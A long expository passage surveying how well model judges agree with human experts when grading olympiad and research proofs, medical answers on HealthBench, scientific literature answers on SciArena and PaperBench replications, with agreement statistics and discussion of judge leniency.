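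A reference solution may help cheap judges more than expensive ones. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges reference solutions for the proofs in IMO-GradingBench and measured only whether they agreed with the expert on a pass, meaning at least 6 marks out of 7. On a sample of 200 proofs, failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, a model that anyone can download, reached 87.5% in the best of its four runs at about a hundredth of the cost of Opus, but it averaged 85.1%, so it was about as good as Opus.

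Grayzel contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which the judges had no reference solutions and cheap models trailed expensive ones by about 10% in accuracy. With references, the expensive models were still better at ranking proofs by quality: Opus's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the experts' marks, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

Grayzel also ran three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs and combined their verdicts in different ways. The experts passed 341 of the proofs. The counts below follow from the published rates.

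| Rule | Proofs passed | Passed, but the expert failed them | Failed, but the expert passed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 340 | 63 | 64 |
| At least two of three judges pass it | 418 | 107 | 30 |
| All three judges pass it | 310 | 45 | 76 |

Requiring all three judges to agree cuts the number of wrongly passed proofs from 107 to 45, but it fails 46 more good ones. Even under this strict rule, about one pass in seven is wrong. The false positive rate is lower, at 7%, or 45 of the 659 bad proofs. The share of passes that are wrong also depends on how many of the proofs are good. If only 5% of the proofs deserved to pass and the judges made errors at the same rates, more than 60% of the passes would be wrong. For a difficult problem that models rarely solve, a pass from this panel would only be a reason for an expert to read the proof.

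### Planted errors

If experts overlook flaws, testing a judge against their labels can't show whether it overlooks the same ones. Adding known flaws deliberately avoids this problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each new version, they chose a target mark, then added errors that would lower the score to that mark under the marking scheme. The resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 human-made solutions with known faults, such as a lemma applied without justification.

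Two experts independently graded the solutions out of 7. They gave the same mark on 58% of them and were within one mark on 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. It would be unrealistic to expect a model judge to match one expert's exact marks much more often than another expert does.

Even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, all 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested stayed below 0.70, short of the experts' 0.76. With only the problem and the proof, the best model reached 0.53. The extra material helped here, unlike in the Open Proof Corpus, probably in part because a judge can't easily guess how many points a particular gap would lose at an olympiad. A judge doesn't need to know that to decide only whether a proof is correct. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did worse with the extra material. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often couldn't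 follow the reference solution and invented details instead.

Several judges gave marks that were far too high. With the standard prompts, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 to 1.8 marks too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 gave more than 2 too many. Asking the same model 16 times and taking the most common mark made the marks more consistent but improved agreement only slightly, because a model that misses a flaw once usually misses it again.

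Ospanov and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the task so that the model first writes the strongest argument for each mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these arguments are, concentrating on the marks that look most plausible. Gemini 3 Pro's weighted kappa rose from about 0.45 to 0.63, and its average excess fell to about a third of a mark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four models in this comparison, stayed at 0.66.

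The test has 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little, and the errors people plant may differ from the ones models make. The test also leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, which Ospanov and colleagues had used to write a larger synthetic set. But the gap between the experts and the models is stronger evidence than a similar gap on ordinary labels would be, because the errors were planted deliberately.

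### Research-level proofs

Olympiad graders usually have an official solution and know all the mathematics involved. Neither is guaranteed in research, where a proof may depend on results that only a few specialists know. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level problems in their own fields and to grade models' answers from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). Several people graded the answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%, with a kappa of 0.40.

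Schmitt and colleagues' graders mostly agreed on whether the final result was correct (93.7%), but much less on whether an answer contained incorrect logic (66.7%). Some second graders had marked a solution as wrong because they did not know that a result it cited existed and applied. Schmitt and colleagues expect fewer such mistakes in the benchmark's actual scores, because each problem's author grades the answers to it. In the Open Proof Corpus, the usual mistake was the opposite, with graders accepting flawed proofs. Agreement can also vary a lot within one small group of graders. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of human graders on answers to 11 graduate problems in graph theory. Its model judge disagreed with the human graders mainly about long-winded or nearly complete proofs.

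The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, is a test of judges on recent research-level work. A group at the Technion in Israel published ten problems about formulas for constants such as π. The group had unpublished proofs for eight, and the other two were open conjectures. Participants, nearly all using AI, sent in 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. The organisers' paper, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), compares model judges with human reviewers on 137 submissions to the eight proved problems, excluding submissions that were later replaced by newer versions.

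The reviewers rated each written proof as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and judged the accompanying code separately. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, none of which was its developer's strongest model, did the same. Each model judged the submissions twice, once directly and once after a pipeline had prepared extra material. The pipeline runs the code, summarises the proof and the code separately, lists possible problems in each, and then checks for conflicts between the two. The table pools the three models' verdicts.

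| | Written proofs, direct | Written proofs, pipeline | Code, direct | Code, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reviewers | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Agreement from always giving the commonest verdict | 39.4% | 39.4% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Judge stricter than the reviewers | 13.9% | 18.0% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Judge more lenient than the reviewers | 20.0% | 18.7% | 37.5% | 25.8% |
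| False positives, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

On code, direct judging had no higher raw agreement than labeling everything partial would have. The judges' kappa of 0.26 shows that their verdicts still contained some information. The last row also understates the false-positive rate, because it divides by all verdicts, including those on correct work. The judges accepted about 12% of the inadequate written proofs and 30% of the inadequate code. With the pipeline, these rates fell to 8% and 15%.

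The pipeline made the judges stricter, which helps only if they were too lenient before. On code, 135 of their verdicts had been too lenient and 30 too strict. The pipeline removed 42 lenient mistakes and added 9 strict ones, so agreement rose. On written proofs, the mistakes were more evenly split, with 82 too lenient and 57 too strict. The pipeline removed only 5 lenient mistakes and added 17 strict ones, so agreement fell even though fewer flawed proofs passed. The share of correct proofs that received too low a verdict rose from 28.4% to 35.8%.

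A likely cause is that the pipeline gives the judge a list of possible problems, and it can find some in almost any long proof. For code, the pipeline also supplies facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether a program runs. Sorani and colleagues did not test the parts of the pipeline separately, so this explanation is a guess.

Only one person reviewed each part of a submission, so the reviewers' error rate can't be estimated by comparing their verdicts. The human verdicts are also not fully independent of the AI tools. Reviewers consulted the people who wrote the problems, but for everything except Lean code they also read AI summaries from the same kind of pipeline and paid special attention to the issues it had flagged. They also used OpenAI's Codex to check derivations. Other models had written the summaries, but a person and a judge are more likely to agree when both start from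 a list of suspected issues. This could explain some of the pipeline's gain on code, but not the drop in agreement on written proofs.

### Checking the suspected errors

If a list of suspected errors makes a judge too strict, one remedy is to check each error on the list. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) do this with OSVerify, described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. A model divides a proof into pieces and looks for errors in the whole and in each piece, always with the full proof in view. For each suspected error, a model then decides 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of the 16 verdicts on any single error are "serious". Nie and colleagues expected this to work because deciding whether a particular step fails is easier than searching a long proof for a step that might.

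The researchers tested OSVerify on solutions to problems from First Proof, a collection of unpublished research problems whose answers experts already know. They set each method's cut-off so that it wrongly rejected no more than 5% of the valid solutions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, a vote among 16 verdicts on the whole proof caught 35.9% of the invalid solutions, and OSVerify caught 58.0%. If one solution in ten were valid, an expert checking the solutions that passed would need to read about seven to find a valid one with voting, and about five with OSVerify. Results on new proofs would probably be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose the cut-offs using the same solutions they tested on.

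The judge in that test was deliberately weak, to imitate problems that are too hard for the judge, and it still accepted 42% of the invalid solutions. With stronger models, Nie and colleagues used OSVerify to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, though the main conclusions survived after corrections. The method also found mistakes in papers that leading journals had already published. Referees and authors had all missed those mistakes, which supports the suspicion that expert labels on difficult proofs contain shared oversights. So when a judge rejects a proof that an expert accepted, someone should look at the judge's objection before counting the rejection as an error.

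### What a machine-checked proof settles

Participants in the Ramanujan Challenge could also submit proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step. If a complete Lean proof passes, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, however clear or persuasive the explanation is. Nobody has to search a long argument for hidden gaps, the task on which the olympiad graders made most of their mistakes and model judges do badly.

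Someone still has to check that the proof is complete and that it proves the intended theorem. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add an unproved claim as an axiom. The file still compiles, although Lean reports the gaps to anyone who looks for them. The human reviewers accepted none of the Lean submissions that used such devices, compared with 58% of the rest. The pipeline in the Ramanujan Challenge detected these devices automatically.

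Checking the statement is harder to automate, because it means comparing a formal sentence with what a mathematician meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula copied directly from a textbook can change meaning. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other is true whatever it concludes, so a valid proof of it does not establish the intended result. For one open conjecture in the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers assessed the Lean files in four submissions. One gave a correct and complete Lean proof of the conjecture, and one proved only partial results. The other two had serious problems and did not formalise the conjecture's statement.

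A reviewer can therefore concentrate on the definitions, the axioms and the final statement, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof. But Lean checks only the formal version. Even when the Lean files contained no placeholders or added axioms, the reviewers judged only 49% of the accompanying written proofs correct. A reader who wants to rely on the written proof or learn from it still needs someone to grade it.

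## Medical answers: physicians, rubrics and a model grader

No program can check medical advice the way Lean checks a proof. HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, instead assesses each reply with many small yes-or-no questions. Physicians wrote the questions, and a language model answers them. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the system being tested writes the next reply. OpenAI also published tens of thousands of physicians' verdicts on such replies, so other researchers can test the grader.

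### From an answer to a score

Each conversation has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The grader, originally GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and judges only whether the reply meets that criterion. Meeting a criterion with negative points means that the reply made the mistake it describes.

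Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a UK government version of the benchmark, works through an illustrative case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. One criterion offers 7 points for safety monitoring instructions. The reply tells her to check her blood sugar before meals and at bedtime, watch for shakiness, sweating and confusion, and carry glucose tablets or juice. The judge marks the criterion as met. The reply also meets the three other positive criteria, worth 5, 6 and 4 points, and avoids two mistakes that would have cost 8 and 2 points. Its score is the points earned divided by the maximum of positive points:

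$$\frac{5+7+6+4}{5+7+6+4} = \frac{22}{22} = 1$$

If the judge had missed the monitoring instructions, the score would have been 15/22 = 0.68. If it had wrongly marked the reply as inventing clinical information, the score would have been (22 − 8)/22 = 0.64. A single wrong verdict can lower a perfect reply's score by about a third. A system's overall score is the average of its scores across all conversations.

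### The grader's test against physicians

The physicians' verdicts cover 34 general "consensus" criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply judged on one criterion. Most cases (94%) have exactly two verdicts, each from a different physician.

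Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would reach 77% raw agreement. OpenAI therefore used a statistic called macro F1, which gives equal weight to the two possible verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that uses the same method, defines it as

$$F1_{\text{met}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

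Here $TP$ is the number of cases that both the grader and the physician mark as met, $FP$ the number that only the grader marks as met, and $FN$ the number that only the physician marks as met. The formula for "not met" is the same, except that the number of cases both mark as not met replaces $TP$. The grader that always answers "met" would score about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of the verdicts, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against each other.

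Macro F1 is easier to interpret after conversion to kappa. If two raters mark the same share $q$ of cases as met and disagree on a share $d$, then

$$\text{macro } F1 = 1 - \frac{d}{4q(1-q)}, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{d}{2q(1-q)}, \qquad \text{macro } F1 = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}$$

GPT-4.1's 0.709 then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, and the physicians' 0.681 to about 0.36. With $q = 0.77$, the physicians' figure implies that they disagree on 22.6% of cases, and they actually disagree on 22.5%. The same formula implies that GPT-4.1 disagrees with any one physician on 20.6% of cases.

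Borgohain and Mariathas also cite OpenAI's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model. These figures are probably macro F1 values for different groups of conversations, because physicians gave matching verdicts on 77.5% of cases overall, which is above that range.

When two physicians agree with each other, the grader contradicts them in about 12% of cases. This estimate comes from the grader's 20.6 points of overall disagreement. When the physicians split, the grader matches one and misses the other, so split cases account for 11.3 of those points. The other 9.3 points come from the 77.5% of cases on which the physicians agreed, and 9.3 is about 12% of 77.5. By the same calculation, a third physician would contradict an agreeing pair in about 15% of cases.

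The limit set by split verdicts is at least 0.80, because a grader that matched every unanimous verdict would score that much however it judged the splits. The grader's 0.709 is below that limit, although Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the score mostly reflects it. But a third physician would also score below 0.80, and when a grader or a third physician contradicts the first two physicians, we can't tell from the verdicts who is right.

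### Where physicians disagree

To find out why verdicts vary, Borgohain and Mariathas recorded each one as 1 (met) or 0 (not met). They fitted a model that starts from the overall average and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each physician and each criterion. The physician accounts for only 2.4% of the variance, so a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is unexplained.

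Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians are not the main cause of disagreement. The criterion matters much less for disagreement than for the verdict, explaining only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians split.

Only part of the 81.8% is disagreement between physicians about the same reply. If one reply clearly meets a criterion and another clearly doesn't, their verdicts differ even when every physician agrees, and the model counts that difference as unexplained too. The rate at which two physicians disagree on the same case, about 22%, gives an estimate of each part. Half of that rate, 0.11, is the variance of verdicts within a case, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. After subtracting the physicians' 2.4%, about 58 of the 81.8 points are disagreement about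 the same reply, and about 23 are differences between replies.

Physicians disagreed more often about borderline answers. They split on only 1.9% of cases where nearly all verdicts on the answer were "met", but on 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is automatic, since an answer can't have mixed verdicts unless some physicians disagree or its results vary between criteria. The pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas excluded the case itself from the measure of quality, but it explained only 3% of the variation.

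A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Verdicts were split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain. They were split on 28.0% of cases where the uncertainty came from missing context or ambiguous wording, which more information could resolve.

Medical uncertainty made no difference to physicians' disagreement, possibly because they can agree that a reply admits the evidence is weak without agreeing on the best treatment. When context is missing, they have to decide whether the reply should have asked for it or answered anyway. This was not an experiment, since nobody added the missing details to the same conversations, and the kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

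The data also can't separate differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in a physician's own judgments, because no physician marked the same case twice. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

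### The argument for replacing physicians

HealthBench's results are often taken to justify using a model in place of physicians. The argument has four premises:

1. Physicians' verdicts are the right standard for whether an answer meets a criterion.
2. Physicians disagree, so it is unreasonable to demand that a grader match them more often than they match each other.
3. The grader matches them at least that often.
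4. If a grader disagrees with physicians no more often than they disagree with each other, its disagreements are also of the same kind as theirs.

If all four premises are true, replacing a physician with the grader makes no important difference. The test above supports the third for the 34 consensus criteria. The fourth is usually unstated, and the agreement rate gives no evidence for it.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) turns the argument into a formal rule. Three senior physicians marked the same answers, and each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician settling their disagreements. The grader passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The comparison between physicians is careful, but the second criterion is flawed because using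 fewer test cases widens the interval, which makes a less precise test easier to pass.

### Equal agreement with different errors

Suppose one physician marks 500 of 1,000 answers as adequate. A second physician accepts 100 that the first rejected and rejects 100 that the first accepted, so the total stays at 500. A judge accepts 170 that the first physician rejected and rejects 30 that the first physician accepted, so its total is 640. The second physician and the judge each agree with the first physician on 80% of answers, but replacing the second physician with the judge raises the pass rate from 50% to 64%.

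Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, found signs of this kind of leniency. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and asked whether models' replies handled the missing text appropriately, for instance by asking a question. On a sample of 50 replies, four model judges accepted 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician but differed only slightly from the other. Their average acceptance rate was 21 points higher than the rate based on the majority vote of a three-member clinical panel, and 29 points higher on the 28 replies where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing. The size of this difference is uncertain because Afrasyab was himself on the panel and many of the deletions cut a word in half.

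The judges also agreed more with each other than with the panel. Their kappa with each other was 0.65 over all 200 replies, and their kappa with the panel's majority was 0.20 to 0.43 on the sample. Adding more judges would not correct a leniency that they share.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between a model judge and medical experts, higher than the kappa between physicians on HealthBench. But a senior physician who reviewed 74 disagreements found that the experts paid attention to clinically relevant mistakes, while the judge relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference answer.

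A judge can also match physicians on one medical task but not on another. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to diagnoses and treatment plans in seven studies. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score the same answers using the published rubrics. The table shows the best judge for each task.

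| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best judge's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Clinical reasoning on the journal's Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

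No judge reached the physicians' level on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, which use a 19-point rubric, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians only 30% and 28% of the time. Even a judge with high agreement could be biased. On the emergency cases, Claude's agreement rate was 91%, above the physicians' 88%, but it gave an average score of 82%, while physicians gave 78%. On the published journal cases, Claude was much too strict, giving an average of 71% where physicians gave 88%.

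### Agreement with whom?

The argument also depends on which people set the standard. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo to 25 questions in their field (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, 2024). GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Lay people who compared the same answers agreed with the judge 80% of the time in both fields.

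Szymanski and colleagues suggest that developers had trained these models mostly on lay people's preferences. The experts' comments fit this explanation. The experts objected to harmful advice that the judge overlooked, such as telling people their probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. They also preferred short, clear answers that would not overwhelm a patient, while the judge tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer.

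The study is small, and its judge is several generations old. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 points in each field, but with 25 questions, that may reflect a single question. The result is still a useful warning about the choice of standard. Comparing experts and crowd workers, Narayanan (2026) found in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* that a judge can track one group and hardly track the other on the same texts. Statistical tests of whether a model can replace human annotators don't remove the problem either, since Calderon and colleagues warn that weak annotators can make a judge look good.

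Experts can be a weak standard on some questions. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on pairs of medical answers that clinicians had compared. On safety, they report a kappa of 0.311 between the judge and clinicians, which they describe as close to the 0.306 between clinicians. Clinicians agree so little here that matching them is a weak test. The two figures are also not quite comparable, because the 0.311 comes from 148 pairs with a unanimous verdict. When each clinician's review counts separately, as in the comparison between clinicians, the judge's kappa is only 0.204. The test set also includes only pairs on which all clinicians chose the same overall winner or all called a tie, so it leaves out many of the borderline answers that cause most disagreement.

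The criteria can also be wrong for the patient's country, even when a physician and a judge agree that a reply meets them. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and clinical guidelines. The grader's verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when it simply graded again. Even so, the ranking of 18 models hardly changed, with 14 of the 153 pairs of models switching order (Kendall's tau of 0.817).

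### Replacing one grader with another

The argument implies that any grader that matches physicians as well as they match each other could replace a physician. Two such graders should then give similar scores. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' results allow a test of this, because they graded HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B, a model anyone can download, instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma's macro F1 on the physicians' verdicts was 0.698, against 0.672 for the physicians themselves, so it meets the same standard as GPT-4.1.

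The table shows three graders' scores for gpt-oss-120b at its low reasoning setting. "Hard" is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. "Consensus" uses only the 34 general criteria that physicians' verdicts cover.

| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

With Gemma as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, the score was 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark and 11.6 higher on Hard, but 6.4 lower on Consensus. The GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI, which graded a separate set of replies, so small differences between the replies could explain part of the gap. But on the full benchmark and Hard, Gemma's scores were higher than those OpenAI reported even for the high reasoning setting, so the grader is the more likely cause. Gemma and Qwen graded identical replies, and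 their scores still differed by 9.4 points on the full benchmark, 15.8 on Hard and 5.9 on Consensus.

Scores shifted more on Hard because a lenient grader can only add points that a stricter one withheld, and replies to hard questions miss more points. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, gpt-oss-120b missed 47.0 points on the full benchmark and 77.2 on Hard. Gemma restored about 15% of the missing points in both cases, and Qwen about 35%. Restoring a fixed share of missing points cannot explain why Gemma was stricter on Consensus.

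Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, which account for most of a reply's possible points. The physicians judged only the 34 general criteria, so their verdicts could not have revealed this leniency and cannot show which grader is more accurate on the conversation-specific criteria.

The Inspect Evals maintainers found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On 250 conversations from Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with the 2% that OpenAI had published. On Consensus, its error rate was 22% instead of 12%. The maintainers had also compared three small judges on the physicians' verdicts and found no statistically significant difference between them, but that is poor evidence that the judges' scores are interchangeable.

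### When physicians can't mark everything

Defenders of model graders can grant all of this and still argue that no better standard is available at scale. Agnoli and colleagues, for example, assessed Google's AI-written search summaries on 41,180 HealthBench criteria. Their coders had no clinical training, and marking so many criteria by hand was not feasible, so the alternative to a model grader was a much smaller study or none. Using a single model grader also means that every system is graded with the same tendencies, while a new panel of physicians might be stricter or more lenient than the last.

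This is a good reason to use a grader, but its scores may still differ from those physicians would give. Physicians' own verdicts are a better standard and are available on a small scale. In the Japanese study, two physicians marking the same replies agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria (kappa 0.51), and a group that included other physicians then settled their disagreements. A few hundred such verdicts could show whether a grader is too lenient. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends testing a judge separately on each criterion, because agreement can be good on one and poor on another.

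Physicians' scores can also improve a judge. Buckley and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the scores from 2 to 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Showing the model a few scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes lowered agreement. A judge trained on physicians' scores learns that panel's standards, including any leniency. Buckley and colleagues suspect this is why their judge gave high marks to at least one doubtful diagnosis.

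Ideally, a grader would settle the clear cases and pass the borderline ones to a physician, but this is still hard to do. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would split on, using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one split case and one unanimous case, their best model assigned the higher risk of disagreement to the split case only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Model graders don't reliably flag uncertain cases either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), strong graders came close to the agreement of individual physicians but rarely abstained, so few answers would have reached a physician for a second look.

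## Academic work: answers from the literature and replications of papers

On SciArena, a site built by researchers at Yale and the Allen Institute for AI, the person who asks a question also judges the answers, whereas the physicians who tested HealthBench's grader judged replies to other people's questions. The questions on SciArena concern scientific literature, for instance why large RNA molecules are hard to characterise for use in medicine. A search system retrieves 30 passages from published papers, and two models each use these to write an answer with citations. The researcher then votes for one answer, calls a tie or rejects both. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *SciArena* 20,832 votes on 47 models up to January 2026.

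### How reliable the votes are

The 102 researchers who took part in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. To stop formatting from influencing the votes, the site converts every answer to plain text in a standard style. It also discards votes from users whose behaviour looks anomalous. Most of the votes probably come from the first phase, because the Allen Institute (Ai2) counted only 3,919 votes from 1,693 users in its closing figures for the site.

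Zhao and colleagues tested the first-phase votes on 400 questions. A second researcher from a closely related field gave the same verdict 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. When researchers judged their own examples again after at least two weeks, they repeated their verdict 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. Unless they remembered their earlier votes, most of the disagreement between researchers comes from lasting differences in opinion rather than carelessness. HealthBench's data could not separate these two causes.

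The team also checked 133 votes from the public phase and called 9% of them wrong and another 17% debatable. Only one team member checked each vote, so these figures depend on individual opinions.

Length and citations had modest effects on the votes. Zhao and colleagues added them to the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each system's strength from its wins and losses. The coefficient for length was 0.141, which means that if two answers are otherwise equal, one that is a unit longer on the length measure has a 53.5% chance of winning. On Chatbot Arena, the coefficient was 0.25, which gives a 56% chance. The number of citations hardly mattered (0.039). Citations that supported the answer helped it (0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it about as much (−0.154). On Search Arena, a similar site for general questions, both kinds helped. However, o4-mini decided which citations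 were supportive, so the evidence that researchers reward accurate citations depends on a model judge.

### Judges against researchers' votes

Zhao and colleagues built SciArena-Eval, a test of model judges, from 2,000 researcher votes across four broad disciplines, leaving out ties. A judge sees the question and both answers and has to pick one. OpenAI's o3 did best, matching the researcher's vote 65.1% of the time. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting reached 63.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 57.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so o3's kappa is only 0.30.

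Disagreement among researchers explains part of the shortfall. The same calculation as for chat votes suggests that a judge that always sided with the majority would match between 82% and 90% of the votes, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions. Noise and differences in taste therefore account for roughly 10 to 18 of the 35 points that o3 missed, and o3 itself accounts for the other 17 to 25. Its share is probably larger, because the 82% seems to include ties, and people usually agree more often when ties are left out.

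We can estimate how often o3 would agree with cleaner votes by applying the same correction for wrong labels that we used for GPT-5's proof grading. If 10% of the votes go against the majority of researchers and o3's mistakes are unrelated to them, o3 agrees with the majority (0.651 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 69% of the time. If we count all the wrong votes in the public check and half of the debatable ones as errors, about 18% in total, the estimate rises only to 73%.

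The second researchers matched 82% of the votes even though they had not asked the questions, so the asker is not the only person who can judge what was wanted from an answer. They did know the field, and the judge also worked without the retrieved passages, so it could not check whether a cited paper supported a claim. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether supplying the passages would help. The votes also don't show whether the judge missed factual mistakes or did not share researchers' taste, for instance in how much technical detail an answer should give.

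The newest judge in this test was GPT-5, from 2025. Newer models might do better, but on chat answers, judges from 2026 matched human votes only about as often as GPT-4o did.

### Grading a replication in small parts

A judge can avoid much of this problem with taste if it only has to decide whether work meets a specific requirement. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to a very large task, in which an AI agent must replicate a machine-learning paper without using the authors' code. The researchers selected 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and worked with one author of each paper to write its rubric. The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria in total, each small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes. Grading a whole replication by hand can take tens of hours.

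Each rubric is a tree that breaks the paper's main results into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in pass-or-fail criteria. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts directly below it. For example, if one part has a weight of 3 and a score of 0.5, and the other has a weight of 1 and a score of 1, the branch scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625.

The benchmark has three types of criteria: code, execution and result. For example, one of the papers presents a method for predicting which examples a model will forget, which includes a term based on how often examples are forgotten. A code criterion is met if the agent has written a program to produce the predictions needed for the experiment. An execution criterion is met if the version without the frequency term has run on every model and data set. A result criterion is met if removing the term lowered the accuracy score,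 as it did in the paper. The benchmark runs the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so that the judge can distinguish new results from numbers the agent had already written into its files.

The judge receives the paper, the rubric, one criterion and the ten files it has ranked as most relevant. To test it, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and used their grades as the reference labels in a test called JudgeEval. With o3-mini as the model, the judge had an accuracy and an F1 score of 0.83 and cost \$66 per replication. The larger o1 scored 0.84 and cost \$830. Starace and colleagues call the o3-mini judge a reasonable stand-in for a person, but less accurate than an expert.

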